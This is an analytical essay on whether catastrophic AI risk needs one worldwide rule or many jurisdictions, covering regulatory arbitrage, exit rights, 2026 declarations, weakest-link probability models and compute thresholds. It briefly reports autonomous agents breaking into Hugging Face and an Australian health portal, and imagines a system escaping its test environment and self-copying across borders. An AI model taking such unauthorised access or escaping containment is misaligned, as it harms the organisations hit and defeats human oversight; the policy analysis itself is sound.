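# Many Independent Jurisdictions or One Worldwide Rule: Controlling Catastrophic AI Risk Without Permanent Rule

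## The two dangers a worldwide AI rule must balance

International control of artificial intelligence means rules on developing powerful AI systems that apply in more than one country, and perhaps in all of them. Each government makes AI law for its own country, but an AI system can cause harm anywhere. Australians, for example, have no vote on how an American company tests its agents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. It also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

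One worldwide rule would seem to be the remedy, but someone would have to enforce it everywhere, and an enforcer nobody can escape is also a danger.

A jurisdiction is a territory whose authorities make and enforce their own law, usually a country but sometimes a region such as California or a union of countries such as the European Union. Having many jurisdictions has long protected people against bad government, partly because they can leave. Books that one government bans can also be printed across the border, and a failed policy is easier to recognise when a neighbour has tried something else. But a company that dislikes a safety law can leave too, so dangerous AI development can move to wherever the law permits it.

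### Two ways to fail

Neither failure has happened yet, so both of the following stories are invented.

Suppose that in 2030 all but a few governments forbid companies to train an AI system beyond a fixed amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) used to make a model. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no system to test yet. The governments want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody can show how to keep such a system under control.

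A company close to the limit wants to exceed it, so it sets up a subsidiary in a country that never joined the agreement (a non-party) and whose government welcomes the investment. Eighty engineers move there, and the subsidiary rents a data centre. Nobody has broken a law. Ten months later the engineers finish training, the system escapes its test environment, and hospitals in the countries that had the ban lose their records.

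The company's move is called regulatory arbitrage, which means shifting an activity, or its legal home, to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. The country that lets it in is called a permissive host. Something close to this already happens with AI chips. The US restricts sales of its best chips to China, but a Chinese developer can rent access to them over the internet from a data centre in a third country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department published interim rules to restrict that remote access, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials wrote those rules to hold back a rival rather than for safety, but developers can get around them in the same way.

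Now suppose that the governments in the story respond by creating a global authority with a register of every large stock of AI chips, inspectors who may enter any data centre, and the power to shut one down. They make membership compulsory, since one country outside would be enough to repeat the disaster. The founding treaty grants these powers for five years. In the fifth year the directors report that the danger remains. They may well be right, but only they can see the evidence. The members extend the powers, and later extend them again. By the twentieth year the directors choose their own successors, and when one country's parliament votes to leave, the authority shuts down its data centres the next morning. No foreign government can help, because every government is a member.

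Permanent rule, or lock-in, is a political order that nobody, inside or outside it, can remove or reform any longer. Long rule is less severe. The Soviet Union lasted almost seventy years, but it ended, and throughout that time its citizens could compare it with other countries.

Each power in the second story is meant to fix a weakness in the first. The authority covers all countries because one gap was enough, controls the chips because companies can move, and forbids withdrawal because a state that withdraws may become the next permissive host. A designer who fixes only the first problem will therefore tend to create the second, even if the directors have no bad intentions at the start.

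The usual compromise is a floor, a small set of prohibitions that apply everywhere, above which each jurisdiction makes its own law. The floor might be a single ban on training AI systems beyond a certain limit without inspection. Jurisdictions would still decide their own taxes, policing, speech and schools, and most AI law, such as who pays when a medical chatbot gives bad advice. The idea is much easier to settle than how small a floor can be and still work, and whether it would stay small.

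### Three kinds of exit

An exit right lets a person, firm, region or state leave a political or legal order. When a firm uses it to escape a rule, it is engaging in regulatory arbitrage. The other cases need separate treatment because a worldwide AI rule affects each one differently, so an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

When a person emigrates, the political order they leave stays in place with one fewer resident. A floor does almost no harm to this person, because a dissident who flees finds the same ban on training dangerous systems in the new country, but different judges, police and press. The risk to emigration is a side effect, since governments that fear arbitrage may decide that AI specialists carry the forbidden knowledge with them and stop them at the border.

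Secession is harder, because a region takes its territory with it, including any data centres there. International lawyers dispute how far a new state inherits the treaties of the old one. If it inherits none, each secession could create a state where AI developers can work outside the agreement. If it inherits all of them, people who have just won their independence are bound by an agreement they never signed. An AI agreement should settle this in advance, and could do so in a sentence or two.

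A state can leave a treaty without anyone moving. It gives notice, and when the notice takes effect, it is no longer a party but still has all its chips and engineers. This makes withdrawal the most dangerous kind of exit for a safety rule. It is also the kind that matters most if the authority enforcing the rule goes bad, because people can't escape by emigrating when that authority governs every country. A ban on withdrawal would still let dissidents flee a cruel government, but it would stop states from escaping a cruel authority. People who defend or attack "exit" in general often mean only emigration or only withdrawal.

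### Where governments stood in early December 2026

A global authority was still far off. Governments issued a series of declarations on AI between late September and late November, but none was a treaty.

The call that goes furthest towards an international institution came from Norway and Finland. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. "Frontier" models are the most capable of their time. The signatories also ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The text gives no number for these thresholds and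 proposes no bans.

Press counts of the signatories differ. The official list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. It includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, India or France. The list stayed open, and by the second half of November Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, counted 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

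France's own text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, included companies. The first signatories, according to the Canadian technology site BetaKit, were Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, together with ten developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The firms promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta, and BetaKit could not tell how anyone would enforce the promises. By 23 November, dpa-AFX reported, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders behind the call, and he wanted access to markets to depend on accepting its principles. He told a Paris technology summit shortly afterwards that "Europeans have no choice but to accelerate", referring to dependence on American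 and Chinese technology, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). He was sponsoring a safety pledge while urging Europe to move faster, and any agreement will have to withstand that pressure.

The most recent major meeting was the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards but did not want one model for every country. In effect, he was asking for compatible national rules. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would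 be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The hosts' closing statement is a political appeal, and the Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline.

In Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, raised a different worry, that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. She wanted AI laboratories to pay if their agents hack a Barbadian bank, and she wanted the right to switch off any system her government buys. According to Gill, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, which helps explain her position. A low-income state could sign a worldwide ban in good faith but have nobody to notice a breach, so it would depend on whoever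 did the inspecting.

The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, have mostly dealt with each other. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents (fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said publicly which incidents count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. The comparison with the Cold War hotline is therefore loose. An opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The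 Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), observes that in 1963 both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas no shared definition of an AI incident exists.

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and the Chinese one, in which Xi spoke more broadly of keeping AI under human control. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. A spoken understanding may calm fears, but nobody can inspect for compliance with it.

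The United States has consistently opposed worldwide AI rules this year. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) included "the rejection of global governance" in its summary of the American message to the Delhi summit. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a US-led declaration that favors pro-growth policy over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Trump has since said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. The administration has shown limited flexibility. A State Department official saw possible benefits in working with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), and Trump said of AI in Shenzhen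 that "we have to be careful".

Xi has spoken more favourably about controlling AI. At the White House he said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Before the same summit, Trump had said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". But China stayed off the September list and did not sign the Paris Call, so it has not yet had to give anything up to match Xi's words. It also backs an international AI organisation of its own, WAICO, which India has declined to join.

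American officials now use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of every kind, after Trump ordered the name change. A US-China dialogue on "super intelligence" is therefore a dialogue on AI in general, and it does not commit either government to any view about systems that outperform humans at everything.

The same usage appears in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, which has little to do with safety in the sense of the first story. Ten governments signed it: the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes the State Department's summary, in which the signatories describe protecting the technologies and infrastructure behind AI as "a shared endeavour". They are concerned about theft, illicit transfer and hostile acquisition. They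 resolved to set up five working groups, and the summary mentions no penalties. China's foreign ministry responded that nobody should form closed and exclusive blocs in AI, according to Sky News Arabia's *درع دولي لتقنيات المستقبل.. ما هو "إعلان سان فرانسيسكو"؟*. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both this declaration and the September Call, so joining an American supply-chain group does not rule out support for an international institution.

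Judging by their published terms, none of these texts legally binds a government. The September Call is a request, the Paris Call is a pledge with no known enforcement, and the incident channel is a promise in a fact sheet. Researchers outside government have drafted an agreement on superintelligence that includes prohibitions, but no state has adopted it. The measures that had legal force that autumn were national, above all the American chip rules, which the US government wrote and can change on its own.

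### The order of the decisions

Anyone designing or judging a regime first has to decide which risks need a worldwide rule, because a harm that stays within one country gives no reason to accept the danger of a global enforcer. For the remaining risks, they have to estimate how likely development is to move abroad once some countries forbid it. They then have to weigh that against the mistakes that many regulators would catch and a single one would miss, and against the chance that a global authority becomes permanent.

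Those estimates determine how narrow the ban can be and where to enforce it, and controlling AI chips may leave an authority with less to do. The next problem is states that never join. The long campaign against tax and money-laundering havens offers some experience of putting pressure on outsiders. The tools used to pressure outsiders can also be used against dissidents, so safeguards against abuse must be in place before anyone uses them. The terms of exit come last because they depend on what states have joined.

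## Deciding which AI risks need a worldwide rule

A worldwide rule for every AI harm that crosses a border would be the simplest policy, but it would grow to cover most AI law, because almost all AI harms can cross a border. For example, a Californian company's chatbot may give bad medical advice in Kenya. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on legal remedies for AI damage, argues that cross-border harm is inherent in AI supply chains and will probably become more frequent.

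A narrower test has three questions:

1. Could one jurisdiction bring the harm on all the others by permitting a single project?
2. Would the others be unable to protect themselves with their own laws and defences?
3. Would the harm be too large or too lasting for anyone to repair?

The worldwide floor should cover a harm only if every answer is yes. It should not cover the chatbot's advice, because Kenya can fine the company or block the service, and a court can award the patients compensation.

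The test is deliberately hard to pass because international coordination has drawbacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, such coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments, and can involve very long negotiations.

### Weakest links and best shots

The question about a single jurisdiction comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round, low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in where the wall is lowest, so everybody gets only as much protection as the most careless citizen provides. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. For most familiar public goods the contributions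 simply add up. If the contributions are x₁ to x_N, the amount everyone enjoys is:

- weakest link: min(x₁, …, x_N)
- best shot: max(x₁, …, x_N)
- sum: x₁ + … + x_N

Scott Barrett, also an economist, applied the distinction to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, since no country could safely stop vaccinating while the virus still circulated somewhere. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot problem, because one capable country could do it for everyone. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' cuts, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

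Preventing an uncontained AI disaster is like eradicating smallpox, because every country has to succeed. If nineteen countries contain their systems perfectly and a twentieth lets one escape, all twenty are still in danger. Finding good institutions is more like deflecting an asteroid, because one success can be enough. If one country finds a better way to run its courts or pensions, the others can copy it, provided they can see the result and are free to adopt it. A single worldwide rule can raise safety standards in the least careful country, but applied to institutions it would leave the world with one attempt instead of two hundred. How much those extra attempts are worth is a separate question.

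AI safety is also partly a best-shot problem. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to control a superintelligence and publishes it, everyone has it. But every developer would still have to use the method, so the discovery would make the weakest-link problem easier to solve without removing it.

### The chance that one government says yes

Let p be the chance that a given jurisdiction, in a given year, permits a project that would prove fatal to everyone. It avoids that mistake with probability 1 − p. If N jurisdictions decide independently, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one permits a fatal project is

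1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 2% and N = 10, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18% a year. If nothing changed for a decade, the chance would reach 87%. To bring the yearly figure down to 1%, each of the ten governments would have to cut its p to 0.1%, a twentyfold reduction. The 2% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured p. N counts only the countries where a developer could assemble the chips and engineers.

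Real governments also differ. Suppose nine have a p of 0.1% and one has 10%. The total is just under 11%, and it would fall only to 10% if the nine careful governments cut their p to zero. A country that is already strict therefore gains little safety from stricter rules at home.

The formula assumes that governments decide independently, which is doubtful, because governments that read the same reports and fear the same rivals are likely to make similar mistakes. If all ten always erred together, the yearly chance that at least one permits a fatal project would be 2% instead of 18%. As an intermediate case, suppose that governments are reliable except during a military scare, which comes in one year out of twenty, and that in such a year each has a 40% chance of permitting a fatal project. Each government's average is still 2% a year, but the chance that at least one permits such a project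 is about 5%. Nearly all of that risk falls in the scare years, when at least one approval is almost certain. A safety rule that governments can suspend in an emergency would then fail in the years when it is most needed.

Replacing the ten governments with one authority does not remove the danger either. If the authority is no more reliable than an ordinary government, it has a 2% chance of a fatal approval each year and an 18% chance over ten years. It would also need to be more reliable than the governments it replaces.

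### Mistakes made in good faith

This can happen even if no government is reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, however sensible the average is. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

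In their model, a project has a true value V* to the world, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the agent approves the project if the estimate is above zero. When V* is negative, an agent approves by mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one of N agents approves by mistake is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent approves by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance of at least one mistaken approval is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

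In the model, agents are assumed to be unselfish, make independent errors, be able to act alone, and trust their own estimates. Most of these assumptions don't hold for governments. Governments copy one another, which lowers the figure, but they also want tax revenue and military power, which raises it.

Agents who know about the curse can demand stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, each of two agents should proceed only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, correctly argues that the curse is not inherent to independent agents. But a government racing a rival has little reason to hold back in this way. Obeying national law doesn't solve the problem either, because the nation most optimistic about a project is the most likely to allow it, as Bostrom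 and colleagues point out.

The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If every state must ratify a safety treaty before it takes effect, the outcome depends on the government most pessimistic about it, and one government's mistake may block a good treaty. Treaty designers should therefore be wary of requiring unanimity.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that much historical progress came from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds its case on this concession. One reply is that people may remember the successes better than the failures. For AI, another reply is that the historical record contains only gambles that humanity survived,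 so we can learn little from it about gambles humanity would not survive. The objection is a good reason not to apply the argument about the curse to ordinary policy, where countries can learn from each other's mistakes.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument for strong global institutions. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. No government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Bostrom thinks we were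 lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. This definition gives a useful threshold for the question about repair.

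Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups, as in the Szilard story. In Type-2a, powerful actors have the means and an incentive to cause devastation, for example when whoever launches a nuclear attack first can expect to survive. In Type-2b, many actors each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a far worse version of global warming. Type-0 is an accident whose cause is hidden, so people would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination.

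The race to superintelligence looks most like Type-2a. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done if they had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be certain. They might have tested anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Developers who distrust their rivals face the same choice. A worldwide rule would help them wait, but it would help much less in a Type-0 case, since a global authority would probably have approved the project too.

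Bostrom sees two general remedies for the worst cases: preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to bind states. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He also fully accepts the weakest-link argument. If one malicious act could kill billions, he argues, a state that refused such monitoring out of respect for privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

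He does not recommend building any of this. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, and he declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh the costs. Surveillance could help despots stay in power. A captured world government could mean "game over for political progress", since it might never permit experiments that would show people a better way. He also notes that the argument supports only the capacity to prevent devastation, not a general power to make states cooperate on other matters.

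For AI, the argument for surveillance is weaker than the argument for coordination. The most dangerous training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors can monitor data centres instead of ordinary people. That holds only while dangerous systems remain expensive to train. If one person could train such a system on a laptop, the Szilard story would apply.

### The case against a global regulator

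In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls control through a global regulatory authority "both unwise and unlikely to work". He argues that it is unlikely to work because many governments will never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries are developing them, and unwise because it could curtail useful inventions, limit liberties and create hostility between nations. He thinks those risks may be more serious than the ones it removes. He points to nuclear power and advanced aviation, where he says regulation kept American engineers from learning by trial and error.

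He makes exceptions, though. He thinks global accords can help against some malicious uses, and that stricter rules may be necessary for particular applications, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. He also wants people to reserve the word "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, so that they don't exaggerate smaller ones. The test is similarly narrow, since most of the harms that people call AI risks fail it.

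His prediction about bans has held so far, but other evidence is more mixed. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, finds that policymakers in very different political systems increasingly worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and loss of control. Yet the American executive order of June 2026, which the piece treats as a model, is voluntary and rejects mandatory licensing. Governments seem to share these worries but not to accept a prohibition.

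If Thierer is right that some major country will always refuse, the weakest-link problem remains unsolved and just as large. His point about liberties is harder to answer. A comment in the online discussion *What do you think about the vulnerable world hypothesis?* goes further, claiming that narrow interest groups would capture a global surveillance state, as they usually capture states. The comment gives no evidence that this usually happens, and the risk of a permanent authority needs its own estimate. *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?*, a study of earlier international regimes, raises the more practical concern that a central institution may be slow and brittle. It also finds that stringent rules make states less likely to join, which is a good reason to ask them for very little.

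### Sorting the harms

The table applies the test to six AI harms. Its answers are judgements, and the cyberattack row is the least certain.

| Harm | Could one jurisdiction cause it for all? | Could others protect themselves? | Could anyone repair it? | Worldwide rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled superintelligence | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Help with pandemic weapons | Yes | Only in part | No | Yes |
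| Autonomous cyberattack | Yes | In part | Usually | Only for the worst attacks |
| Loss of privacy | Rarely | Mostly | In part | No |
| Job losses | No | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Harmful content | Sometimes | Mostly | Usually | No |

A superintelligence that escaped its developers could copy itself to servers in other countries, and if nobody could shut it down, nobody could repair the damage. To rely on their own AI for defense, other countries would need systems at least as capable as the one that escaped, so they would have to build what the rule forbids. People who think that superintelligence is impossible, or easy to control, will see no need for the rule. The test cannot settle that disagreement, because it sorts harms by their structure and does not show how likely they are. Even so, leading scientists from the United States and China agree on red lines against autonomous replication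 or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, a web page that tracks international efforts.

Pandemic weapons resemble a case Bostrom describes, in which a semi-skilled team of five works for a year to make an agent that can kill billions in a single release. A model that gives such a team expert help is dangerous everywhere if any one country lets its developer publish it for download. Other countries can stockpile vaccines and make laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA, but a determined team would look for a supplier in a country that does not screen. The worldwide rule could therefore cover the models, the DNA suppliers or both. Of the dangers on the list, this may be the easiest to negotiate a rule for, since GCSP finds that almost no government disputes it.

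Cyberattacks are harder to classify. The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that agents can attack an outside organisation without anyone asking them to, and borders do not stop such attacks. But engineers can usually patch the servers and restore the data, and each country can improve its own defences, so police cooperation may be enough for ordinary attacks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes shared procedures for joint investigations and evidence, modelled on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. An AI attack on nuclear command systems, however, could cause a launch, which no one could undo. The test would therefore justify a rule against building systems to attack such targets, but not a rule against AI hacking in general.

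The worldwide minimum rule does not cover privacy, work or content. A government can limit what companies collect about its residents, whatever its neighbours do. A country that automates quickly may put pressure on workers in competing countries, but those countries can still tax, retrain and subsidise. Nobody yet knows which of these policies works best, so it is useful for countries to try different ones.

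A worldwide rule on content would be the most dangerous addition. Governments disagree about what is disinformation and what is journalism, and a global censor could close the foreign press that people under a bad government rely on. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* also proposes a worldwide network, with shared databases, to trace and authenticate AI-generated content. A common label that any phone can read seems harmless, but a database that records who made each video could help police find a satirist who had fled abroad.

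### A wider list, and some doubtful cases

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, sort policy areas by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: harm to other countries, regulatory arbitrage, differences in countries' ability to govern AI, and the need for compatible national standards. Five of the nine areas they examine show strong benefits from internationalisation: oversight of companies that rent out computing power, content provenance (records of where content came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the provenance of training data, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a partner's summary of the same work, recommends national rules or lighter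 cooperation for those four.

Both methods leave privacy to each country. They differ on content provenance, which Dennis and colleagues score high, although no country's failure to label videos would cause a catastrophe elsewhere. Their factors identify areas where cooperation is useful, and states can cooperate on labels without forcing anyone to join. The three-question test gives a much shorter list because it identifies cases where even one refusal is intolerable. The low score for chip distribution as a general policy area does not rule out using chips to enforce one narrow ban, so the two methods need not conflict on chips. Model evaluations and incident monitoring would also help enforce the ban, since inspectors would need both to know whether anyone was breaking it.

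The test is inconclusive for mass persuasion, one of the four dangers on which GCSP sees agreement. A system in one country could manipulate voters in many others. Those countries could block it, but blocking foreign speech also endangers free politics. Voters can usually reverse a bad result at the next election, unless the winner abolishes elections. A ban on covert AI influence campaigns against other countries might be narrow enough for the floor if the United States and China could agree on a definition of "covert".

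The test misses harms that add up across jurisdictions. If many countries each weaken something a little, such as public trust or human control over the economy, no single jurisdiction is to blame, so the test indicates that no worldwide rule is needed, even if the total harm is devastating. This is the Type-2b pattern, and it may call for negotiated limits like those used for emissions.

The most troubling case is a government that uses AI to make its own rule permanent. Its citizens may never be able to repair the harm, but as long as the harm stays inside one country, the answer to the single-jurisdiction question is no. Adding this case to the floor would mean giving some global authority the power to remove governments, which would be at least as dangerous in the wrong hands.

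## Estimating whether dangerous AI development would move abroad

A permissive jurisdiction is dangerous only if developers would go there, and many writers assume they would. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) compares AI developers with merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax, but it names no developer that has moved. Nussbaum's *Offshore* (2023) compares AI developers with shipowners who register their vessels in Panama or Liberia to escape safety, tax and labour rules.

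The comparison with ships is weaker than it looks, because a shipowner can register a ship in another country and keep sailing the same routes. An AI company that registered in Panama but kept its chips and engineers in California would still have to obey Californian law, so it would have to move the training itself to escape a ban on training.

### How governments and firms respond to each other

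Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, describe AI regulation as a game. It starts in one country, whose government decides whether to regulate. It may decline because the harm looks small, because enforcement costs too much, or because the industry has captured the government. If it does regulate, each firm chooses between complying and evading. Firms tend to comply when evasion would cost them more, or when they expect something harsher to follow. If a firm evades, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. The firm can then comply or leave the market.

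Other governments complicate this because they compete for AI firms and investment, and firms can play them off against each other. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes. Countries may keep their own rules and tolerate some evasion, or harmonise them. Firms may adopt one large market's strict standard everywhere, as Apple did when the EU required USB-C chargers. Or the rules may diverge so far that firms need a separate product for each country. The three expect governments to insist on their own rules where it matters most to them and cooperate selectively elsewhere. Their article, *AI regulation* (2025), argues that governments and companies will have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation.

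Most of their examples concern products. A firm that leaves a market to avoid a consumer law loses its customers there. But a firm can avoid a training ban and keep its customers by training abroad and selling at home, unless the home government also bans the product.

Suppose a project would earn a firm $10 billion without restrictions and $4 billion under its home country's limits, and that moving costs $1 billion. The firm gains $5 billion by moving, and the host can take part of that through taxes, jobs or a stake in the company. A country that is the only willing host can ask for nearly all of the gain, but three willing countries will probably bid each other down until the firm keeps most of it. If the home country refuses to let the firm sell anything it trained abroad, and this costs the firm $6 billion, moving would leave it with $3 billion, less than it earns by staying. A host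 would then have to pay the firm more than $1 billion to come, which a government that wants the system for its army might do.

The host also bears little of the danger. A country with 1% of the world's population would suffer about 1% of the deaths in a worldwide disaster but collect all of the tax.

### The case that deregulation doesn't pay

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says it assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that racing makes a country safer overall, and he rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Against the second, he cites a pilot of a US government risk framework in which 67% of participants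 found that it streamlined their work, a 15% rise in funding for financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision, and 80% growth in European AI investment.

If Abiri is right, a country gains little by becoming a permissive host, because whatever it attracts will spread to its rivals within months and most firms can operate under sensible rules anyway.

His evidence on costs comes from frameworks and supervised testing, though, which regulate how developers do their work. A worldwide floor would ban some work outright, and good drafting cannot make a banned training run easier to carry out. The evidence on fast diffusion weakens the case for racing, but it also implies that developers in a permissive host jurisdiction would need less time to catch up. And a government can offer to host developers because it believes in the Regulation Sacrifice, whether or not the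 belief is true.

### What a project has to take with it

A frontier project needs chips, power, staff, capital and customers, and how easily it can move them depends heavily on its size. Two training runs can serve as examples, one using 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 10²⁶ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. California's 2025 frontier AI law begins to apply at 10²⁶ FLOP.

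The table's figures are based on 30-day runs on Nvidia H100 chips, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieve perhaps half of that in practice. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. One H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. Its rental price of $2 an hour is illustrative.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
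| H100 chips | about 770 | about 77,000 |
| Cost to buy them | $24 million | $2.4 billion |
| Cost to rent them | $1.1 million | $110 million |
| Power | 1 megawatt | 110 megawatts |

These are minimum figures, because developers also run many experiments before the final training run.

The small run could use a small part of an existing data centre in dozens of countries. The large one needs as much electricity as about 90,000 American homes, and few countries have that much spare power at a data centre with suitable chips. Leading developers plan to use far more. Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts there in 2026, about eleven times the power the large run needs. A developer cannot move a site like that, and building another takes a year or more even where the government is eager. A large project can therefore move abroad quickly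 only if a suitable data centre already exists there.

Staff can move more easily than buildings, but family ties and visa rules can hold them back. They may not have to move at all, because engineers can control a training run from another continent. If they stay, their home government can still prosecute them. Engineers who emigrate are harder to prosecute, unless the law also covers citizens abroad.

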